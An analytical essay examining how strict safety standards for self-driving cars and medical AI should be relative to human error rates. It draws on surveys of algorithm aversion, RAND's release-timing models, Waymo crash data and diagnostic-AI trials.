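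Some of his examples are weaker than they look. He compares one crash every 3.34 million miles in Teslas using driver assistance with one every 492,000 miles for American drivers in general. But a human supervises the Tesla, and drivers have mostly used the system on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile. The Arizona comparison leaves out mileage. Uber's test cars had driven only about 3 million miles, and human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of killing anyone over that distance. One death is weak evidence, but it suggested that the car was dangerous. Federal investigators later found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her.

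Woods also says little about the best reasons for strictness. He concedes in passing that one bad algorithm multiplied over millions of decisions does more damage than one bad human, and he allows that a higher standard might make sense when we lack information about a machine's performance. But "use whichever is better" doesn't help a regulator who can't yet tell which is better, and a fleet with a good average record can still have a fault that all its machines share. Woods makes a convincing case against demanding perfection, and against any demand that ignores the human alternative, but that isn't enough to show that k should be 1.

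### Do people compare the car with themselves?

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) argues that people judge self-driving cars more strictly than human drivers because of an illusion about their own skill. He says nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they measure the machine against an idealised version of themselves. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who also writes about trust in autonomous systems, starts with the San Francisco blackout, after which a city supervisor called for a hearing, although no Waymo car had crashed and nobody was hurt. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths didn't make the news.

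The contrast with the 115 deaths is unfair to human drivers, who cover roughly nine billion miles a day in the United States. Waymo's fleet is so small that it would go months between fatal crashes even at the human rate, so a day without deaths is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are. A hearing was also a sensible response to a fault that had stopped cars across a city.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested the idea about illusions in three surveys of Americans. They asked half of a nationally representative sample of 1,745 people how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. They asked the other half the same question about a human driver whose safety the company had measured. Everyone also estimated the share of accidents that would disappear if everybody drove as they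 did.

The median respondent claimed to have 66% fewer accidents than the average driver, or about a third as many. Someone who believes this and wants a car as safe as their own driving will demand k = 1/(1 − 0.66) ≈ 2.9. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average, and people who rated their own driving more highly demanded safer cars.

Most people can have fewer accidents than average if a few bad drivers have many. But only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so the next survey asked 896 people to rank themselves against other drivers instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, which shows that many respondents were wrong.

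In the last survey, of 1,925 online workers, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The standard for the machine was 29 points above the 50% midpoint, but 18 of those points applied to human drivers too. Overrating their own driving may explain why people ask so much of anyone who drives them, but it doesn't explain the double standard of asking 11 points more of the machine.

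The researchers also told half of these people about the illusion. Their average rating of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st, and they set a lower standard for human drivers. Their standard for self-driving cars did not change significantly. Reducing the illusion that Slotkin blames therefore widened the double standard. However, all the answers were about imaginary cars, and people may behave differently with real ones.

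A driver can be right to want a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver. Suppose half of a city's drivers have 2 crashes per million miles and the other half have 6, so the average is 4, and a self-driving car has 3. A careful driver who switched to the car would have 50% more crashes, so they are right to keep driving. A careless driver who turns the car down because they wrongly think they drive more safely has twice as many crashes as they would in the car.

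But the careful driver has no good reason to want the car banned. If only the careless drivers switch, the city's average falls from 4 to 2.5, and the careful driver is less likely to be hit by a careless one. People choosing a taxi should compare the machine with the taxi driver, since their own driving skill doesn't affect their safety as passengers.

### Losing confidence after a mistake

Even people who trust a machine at first may drop it too quickly when it makes a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better. They ran five studies with 2,367 people. In three, participants used information from business school applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, they estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then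 chose whether their bonus would depend on a human's forecasts, usually their own, or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some had seen how the model's forecasts turned out, some the human's, some both and some neither.

Human forecasts had more error than the model's in every study, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the states. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing the human's mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. The largest study, with 1,036 people, was a direct replication, which the team ran partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

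In one study, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that a model came within five percentiles of the right answer 47% of the time. People who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%. Judging by the bonuses, the true figure was about 18%, so watching the model had made people's guesses more accurate, and it was reasonable for them to lose some confidence in it. But most people who had watched the model then made the mistake of betting on the human, whose forecasts were that close only about 14% of the time.

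Woods overstates the result when he writes that people "immediately and almost completely lose faith" in an algorithm. In the study he describes, average confidence in the model fell from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. In the largest study, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This doesn't fit Woods's suggestion that people choose humans as a gamble, hoping for a perfect decision.

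Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. In six run by Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019), members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. These results are compatible with Dietvorst's, because the people in Dietvorst's studies who had not seen the model at work also had more confidence in it than in the human. People may expect a lot of a machine and then judge it harshly for its mistakes.

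Reviews that combine many experiments find a small average preference for humans. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 119,358 people, who on average responded to AI 0.15 standard deviations less favourably than to a human doing the same task. At that gap, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 54% of the time. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average gap of 0.21 standard deviations among 76,142 people, and smaller gaps in more realistic studies.

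Individual results vary widely around the averages, from 2.0 standard deviations against AI to 1.5 in its favour in Li's collection. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI aversion or appreciation?* that results vary because people prefer AI only when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Patients may well want tailored decisions, so resistance to AI could be strong in medicine even if the average effect across all uses is small.

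### Judging humans by intentions and machines by outcomes

In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the researcher César Hidalgo describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged acts by a human or a machine. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally dug up a grave. People were less forgiving of machines when the harm was accidental, especially if it was physical. Hidalgo's team then modelled how wrong an act seemed, given how harmful and how intentional people thought it was. Leaving out the constants, the pattern was roughly

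wrongness of a machine's act ∝ harm

wrongness of a human's act ∝ harm × intention

People therefore judge someone leniently for doing great harm by accident, but not for doing it on purpose. If they simply favoured humans, they would judge machines more harshly by about the same amount in every case.

Each of these ways of judging makes sense for its own purpose. Intentions matter when we decide whether to blame a person, and an excavator has none. But anyone choosing between a human driver and a machine is choosing between future outcomes, and good intentions don't make a crash less harmful. Forgiveness becomes a bias when it affects that choice. Someone who counts an accidental death as half as bad when a human causes it (w = 2 in the terms used at the start) will reject a machine unless it causes fewer than half as many deaths.

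### Does the demand behave as a justified one would?

If people wanted stricter standards for machines because the evidence is thin and many machines can share a fault, their demands should ease as good evidence accumulates and grow with the number of machines that share a fault. They should also apply to other engineered products as well as AI.

People respond to evidence about a machine, but unevenly. In Li's review, they were much more willing to accept an AI they thought more capable than humans, but the reliability of its results made no significant difference. Acceptance was higher in tasks that paid a bonus for doing well, so some of the reluctance may disappear when it costs people money. Acceptance has also risen by about 0.02 standard deviations a year, which could reflect better evidence or just familiarity. Bad news can change attitudes much faster. Shariff and colleagues cite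 polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% in the six months that included Uber's fatal crash. The crash was real evidence about Uber's cars, but little evidence about other companies' cars.

People show less sign of thinking about shared faults. Shariff and colleagues asked about a single ride, and a passenger's risk in a car of known safety is the same whether there are ten such cars or a million. Shared faults therefore can't justify the extra 11 points, though doubt about the stated safety level might.

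For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Swedish hospital where an AI was reading breast scans alongside radiologists. The women were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist, because humans make mistakes, and most thought that technology used in healthcare should make none. Only two said that an AI's errors could be catastrophic because they are systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers does limited damage. The interviewer's prepared questions did not mention systematic errors, so more of the women might have agreed if asked. Many also said they would accept an AI that found more cancers than radiologists do, which is a much lower standard than perfection. A better test would present people with the same error rate for one machine and for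 10,000 copies, and see whether they were stricter about the copies.

Evidence from other products is mixed on whether people are stricter about AI and robots in particular. Aviation regulators were strict about mechanical systems long before modern AI, and the public can be strict about simple products too. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The second is safer overall unless the harm it causes is at least 100 times as bad as going unprotected. People seem to especially dislike being harmed by something meant to protect them, which could affect attitudes to driverless cars without being a bias against robots. But lawyers seem to be stricter about advanced document-review software than about keyword searches. Woods reports that they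 tend to trust keyword searches too much, while only 31.1% of those in one survey used the more advanced software in all or most of their cases.

### What is a human decision worth to patients?

The most direct way to measure bias is to state the error rate and change only who decides. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) did this in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, the survey of eye patients mentioned earlier. The 181 participants ranked 13 ways of deciding on further treatment, which differed in error rate, waiting time, whether a human or an AI read the scan, and who, if anyone, checked the result. The team calculated a score for each feature from the rankings. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% scored 0.79, or about 0.16 per percentage point, so the other scores can be converted into percentage points of error.

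| Change | Score gained | Worth the same as cutting the error rate by |
|---|---|---|
| A human reads the scan instead of an AI | 0.02 | 0.15 points |
| A human checks the result instead of an AI | 0.16 | 1 point |
| The result takes one day instead of four | 0.49 | 3 points |
| An AI checks the result instead of nobody | 2.39 | more than 15 points |

On average, then, these people would have been equally happy with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time and a human who was wrong 5.15% of the time. That is a k of about 1.03, far below the values people give when asked in surveys how many errors they would permit. The preference for a human checker was larger, but not statistically significant.

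Participants disagreed more than the average score suggests. Whether a human or an AI read the scan accounted for 10.9% of the importance in individual rankings, compared with 34.4% for the error rate, so the average could be close to zero only because some people preferred the human and others the AI. The participants volunteered through a charity's newsletter and website, and more than half of those who began the survey did not finish it.

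### A bad reason for a good rule

Suppose a city councillor hates driverless cars because of a film about killer robots, and demands that companies try every update on a few cars before sending it to the rest. The rule is a good one despite the councillor's bad reason for it, because a bad update can affect every car at once. A biased cause doesn't make a demand wrong. Woods can therefore be right about why people distrust machines without having shown that a stricter standard is unjustified. He would also have to answer the good reasons for that standard, even if hardly anyone holds them.

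A biased cause does make the demand useless as evidence. If people would ask for k = 4 whether or not machines deserved it, then

P(they ask for it | it is justified) = P(they ask for it | it is not justified)

and learning that they ask for it should not change anyone's mind about whether it is justified. A survey can tell a regulator which cars people are willing to ride in. To set k, the regulator needs facts about the machines.

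People don't always hold a view for the best reason available. Shared faults are a real danger when many hospitals use the same program, but most of the Swedish women said they were strict because technology should not make mistakes. One way to test a stated reason is to remove it and see whether the demand changes. Someone who says they are worried about shared faults could be told that every hospital uses a different program and that the programs fail independently. If they still want the same low error rate, they must have another reason as well.

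An appeal to shared faults might justify the women in asking for a radiologist to read each scan separately, or for a trial of each update at one hospital before the others get it, but it would not justify asking for a program that never misses a cancer.

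## What does a stricter standard cost?

While a hospital waits for a program that never misses a cancer, its radiologists go on missing some. Waiting for safer cars has the same kind of cost, and a simple model gives its rough size:

lives lost by waiting = yearly deaths × share of driving replaced × reduction in risk × years of delay

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If machines would otherwise take over 10% of the driving and halve its risk, a stricter standard that delayed them by five years would result in about 10,000 additional deaths (40,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 5).

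The share in this formula is the share of driving machines would have done without the rule, and so far it is tiny. In early 2026 Waymo's fleet was driving nearly 4 million miles a week, about 0.006% of US driving. Human drivers would have about four fatal crashes a year over that distance, so taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would add four at most, on average. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. At that rate, a year without the cars would mean about 620 more injury crashes, or fewer using the lower human rates in police reports. Estimates of many thousands of lives apply to fleets that nobody has built yet.

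The value of k also limits the loss. A rule of k = 1.25 keeps out only machines that would cut deaths by less than 20%, so if machines would do 10% of the driving, it leads to at most 800 avoidable deaths a year. A rule of k = 5 can lead to up to 3,200. Requiring proof sets no such limit, because it can keep out an excellent machine whose maker can't yet show how good it is.

### What RAND expected in 2017

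RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios from a model by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | about 90% better |
| Later safety | about 90% better by 2035 | about the same |
| Time to reach 80% of US driving | 40 years | 30 years |
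| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Early release saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

In a rough reconstruction, most of the extra half a million lives come from the early cars' head start. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die without the cars, and both the cars' share of driving and their safety grow in a straight line. Early release then saves 840,000 lives by 2070 and late release 432,000, which is close to RAND's ratio. By 2040, when the late cars are just going on sale, the early ones already do 40% of the driving. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing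 autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives RAND's gain over the first 15 years as thousands of lives, so even 57,000 is probably too high.

The result therefore depends on how long the cars need to become nearly perfect without wide use. If testing had made them 90% safer by 2025, waiting until then would have saved about 860,000 lives in the same reconstruction. That is slightly more than release in 2020 would have saved, because RAND assumed that people would adopt safer cars faster. *The Enemy of Good*, the full report by Kalra and Groves, called this possibility implausible. They expected the cars to learn mainly from miles on the road.

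Waymo's experience counts against that assumption. Its cars reached their 82% reduction in injury crashes after driving about as far as Americans collectively drive in 45 minutes. A small fleet achieved this, though work began in 2009 and the figure covers only city streets in mild climates. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes the record as still improving, with caveats, but nobody has shown how much of the improvement came from extra miles.

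Other assumptions have also held up poorly. The 2020 release was a taxi service, not a car that people could buy. In RAND's early scenario, road deaths also rose with travel, but GHSA now puts them at more than 36,000 a year, about the same as in 2016. The forecast that early release saves more lives in the long run has not failed, because most of the period it covers is still ahead, but one of the main reasons for it looks weaker.

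This matters most for cars that are not yet as safe as human drivers. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) asks how to weigh small early risks against larger later gains, and someone could use that trade-off to defend releasing such cars. But if a few hundred cars can learn nearly as much as a million, releasing many of them would injure people for little extra learning.

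### Can a less accurate program save more patients?

A rule that only requires a machine to match a human's accuracy can also be too strict. Mainz and colleagues argue this with an invented example in which doctors and a less accurate program each diagnose 100 patients for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that kills roughly 30% of those who get it. They cite an estimate that each hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death by about 8%. A real program called Sepsis Watch can predict sepsis a median of five hours before doctors would see the signs.

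| | Doctors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 5 | 10 |
| Missed cases, all fatal | 5 | 10 |
| Deaths after a correct but late diagnosis | 10 | 0 |
| Total deaths | 15 | 10 |

The program makes twice as many errors and still saves five lives. It could miss 15 cases before it did as badly as the doctors, so the right k for missed cases is 5/15, or one third.

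The example favors the program because it assumes that early treatment saves everyone the program detects. If five of the ten patients who died after a late diagnosis would have died even with early treatment, both columns total 15. A hospital can also use both the program and doctors. If the doctors keep watching the patients the program has cleared, find eight of its ten missed cases, and lose one of those eight to the delay, three patients die.

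Mainz and colleagues limit the argument to cases where delay is very harmful and unnecessary treatment is acceptable. Antibiotics and fluids do little harm to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis, although overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Removing a healthy breast does serious harm, so the argument does not extend to it.

Their other argument is about money and depends on more conditions. Suppose a program costs $1.5 million a year less than the specialists it replaces but misses two more fatal cancers. Switching to it saves lives overall only if the hospital actually uses the savings to prevent more than two other deaths, at under $750,000 each. The paper cites a study of diabetic screening in Singapore, where programs could save about $15 million a year by 2050, but those savings were expected to come without any loss of accuracy, so the study gives no reason to accept one. They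 also doubt that relieving any number of headaches could make up for a few deaths.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

Delaying the use of AI in medicine may have become much more harmful in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask a patient, order tests, and revise their hypotheses as results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

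Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A rule of k = 3, which requires the machine's error rate to be no more than a third of the human rate, would reject the system for these emergency cases because its 20% error rate is more than a third of the physicians' 53%. If the results carried over to real patients, that rule would cause 33 more wrong diagnoses per 100 such patients.

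It is hard to know how far these results would carry over to real patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that a language model with access to the case file answered each question and made up plausible results for tests that the file didn't mention. A real patient may forget a symptom or lie about drinking, and a real test takes time and can hurt. In the earlier version, none of the hard cases involved a healthy patient, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who had none. The test also would not have penalized a diagnostician for suspecting something rare in everybody.

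The comparison also put the doctors at a disadvantage. The earlier version tested 21 generalists, who would normally have referred many of these patients to a specialist, and EconoTimes notes that the published study still left out specialist teams. Letting physicians look things up raised their score by 14 points, so doctors who could also consult colleagues might do better still. Even so, a 33-point lead on ordinary emergency cases is too large to ignore.

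Microsoft plans to test its diagnostic system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that patients will get their normal care and, if they agree, also talk to the system, so that researchers can compare its advice with the doctors'. Google has already published a study of its own system in real emergency visits, with doctors supervising. Such trials expose patients to little risk and let researchers answer many questions that they can't answer with a simulation, so a hospital has no good reason to delay them.

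Slow approval of updates can also keep less accurate versions in use. Much of the performance of Microsoft's MAI-DxO comes from the language model it runs on. Сизов reports that on the emergency cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. A hospital that had to keep using a version that was 80% accurate while regulators examined one that was 85% accurate would get a third more diagnoses wrong in the meantime.

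### When is a delay worth its price?

Waiting can buy information, which is valuable if it stops a bad machine. Let p be the chance that a machine is good, G the lives a good one saves each year, and B the lives a bad one costs each year. Suppose a delay of t years would reveal which kind it is, and a city that released a bad one straight away would need d years to detect and withdraw it. Waiting is better only if

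(1 − p) × B × d > p × G × t

Suppose the machine has a probability p = 0.8 of being good, a good machine would save G = 2,000 lives a year, and a bad one would cause B = 2,000 extra deaths a year. A five-year wait would then lose 0.8 × 2,000 × 5 = 8,000 lives on average. If the city could withdraw a bad machine within a year, waiting would save only 0.2 × 2,000 × 1 = 400 lives, so the city should wait no longer than three months. But if it had come to depend on the machine and could not remove it for 30 years, waiting would save 0.2 × 2,000 × 30 = 12,000 lives, and a five-year wait would be justified.

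The formula holds only if someone uses the delay to learn more about the machine. If nobody tests it during a ban, its benefits are postponed just as long, but the regulator learns nothing.

### Did Cruise's accident set back driverless cars?

Another argument for waiting is that a crash could provoke a public backlash, a danger RAND raised in 2016. In RAND's 2017 article, Kalra warns that even a fairly safe car could provoke such a backlash, with "potentially the greatest loss of life over time". Kalra concludes that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

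If a machine would save 2,000 lives a year, releasing it two years early would save 4,000. A backlash that kept all such machines off the road for ten years would lead to 20,000 deaths that the machines would have prevented. With these numbers, early release is a mistake only if it raises the chance of that backlash by more than 20 percentage points.

The October 2023 incident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street is a partial test of whether one company's crash sets back the whole industry. General Motors closed Cruise the following year, and The Argument attributes the end of its self-driving programme to the incident. But Cruise's competitor Waymo kept growing, and about four-fifths of its 271 million driverless miles date from 2025 or later. Uber's fatal crash in 2018 also hurt Uber far more than the industry.

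Waymo's growth after the Cruise scandal is evidence against the prediction that a single bad crash stops everyone, but it isn't conclusive. Waymo might have grown faster without the scandal, and the woman injured in the crash survived. An accident that killed 50 people at once could provoke a different response. Part of the reaction was to Cruise's incomplete crash report, which made regulators distrust the company. That kind of backlash is reasonable, and companies can avoid it by reporting crashes honestly, while a rule requiring fewer crashes would not have helped.

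### Should a regulator give way to a mistaken reaction?

Suppose a regulator is confident that a machine is safer than people and that the public will turn against it after its first fatal crash. That reaction isn't evidence against the machine, but it may affect how many people die, so a regulator who cares about deaths can't ignore it just because it is unreasonable. Engineers likewise allow for drivers who ignore speed limits without endorsing speeding.

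One worry is that deferring to public distrust of machines rewards prejudice. We would condemn a hospital that refused to hire a woman as a surgeon because some patients distrusted women. But the hospital would wrong the surgeon, and a rejected machine has no such complaint. The people the machine would have saved do have a complaint, but usually no one can identify them, so their families don't call for hearings. A regulator who relies on public anger to detect harm will therefore hear much more about the harm done by machines than about the harm done by delaying them, and should correct for that.

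Yielding to an outcry can also make the next one more likely, particularly if a competitor learns that outrage can get the standard tightened. It makes sense to try milder remedies first, such as announcing before the launch how many crashes to expect and how many human drivers would have had. If those fail and a long ban is a real danger, a somewhat higher k can be justified as a way of protecting the technology. The regulator should say openly that this is the reason, and lower k again once people have got used to the machine.

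### Letting a machine in by stages

Regulators can approve a machine for some uses and not others. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that when Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, California took them off its freeways but left them on city streets. A restriction like that stops the known harm and keeps most of the benefit.

Approving machines city by city works well when they only have to match the human error rate, but less well when the standard is stricter. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate there to be only 35% lower than that of human drivers. If each city had required at most half the human crash rate, San Francisco would have refused the cars and had about 13 more crashes over the study's 16 million miles.

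Conditional approval lets a company start selling a product while it finishes a trial. But once the product is on sale, the company has little reason to complete a study that might end the sales. The approval should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the company submits the results.

A regulator can combine these ideas by admitting a small fleet first and relaxing the limit as evidence comes in. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Suppose people in a city drive 100 million miles a year and have 4 crashes per million miles. A new company's machine is equally likely to be good, with 1.3 crashes per million miles, or bad, with 8. The table compares four policies over five years.

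| Policy | Crashes if the machine is good | Crashes if it is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never admit it | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wait two years for tests elsewhere | 1,190 | 2,000 | 1,595 |
| Replace all drivers now, withdraw after a year if bad | 650 | 2,400 | 1,525 |
| Replace a fifth of the driving for three months, then decide | 704 | 2,020 | 1,362 |

In the three-month stage, the machines drive 5 million miles. People would have 20 crashes over that distance. The city applies the 95% test described earlier and lets the company expand if its machines have no more than 12 crashes, so k is 1.7. The good machine has a 98% chance of passing (the table omits the 2% chance that it fails), and the bad one has almost no chance. After 25 million miles, the same test allows 83 crashes where people would have 100, which lowers k to 1.2.

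Much of the advantage of starting small comes from deciding quickly. If the city could withdraw a full fleet after three months, replacing all drivers at once would lead to an average of 1,375 crashes, only slightly more than if it started small. A staged rollout helps more when withdrawal is slow or when a fault could affect every car at once, although the city would learn little about such a fault from three months without trouble.

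The early limit will also hold back some machines that are safer than people. A machine with 3.5 crashes per million miles would fail the first stage about nine times in ten. Keeping it at a fifth of the driving would lead to about 40 extra crashes a year in the city, compared with 216 if the good machine were held back in the same way. A strict limit at the start therefore leads to fewer extra crashes than it might seem to, because the machines most likely to fail it are the ones that would have prevented the fewest crashes.
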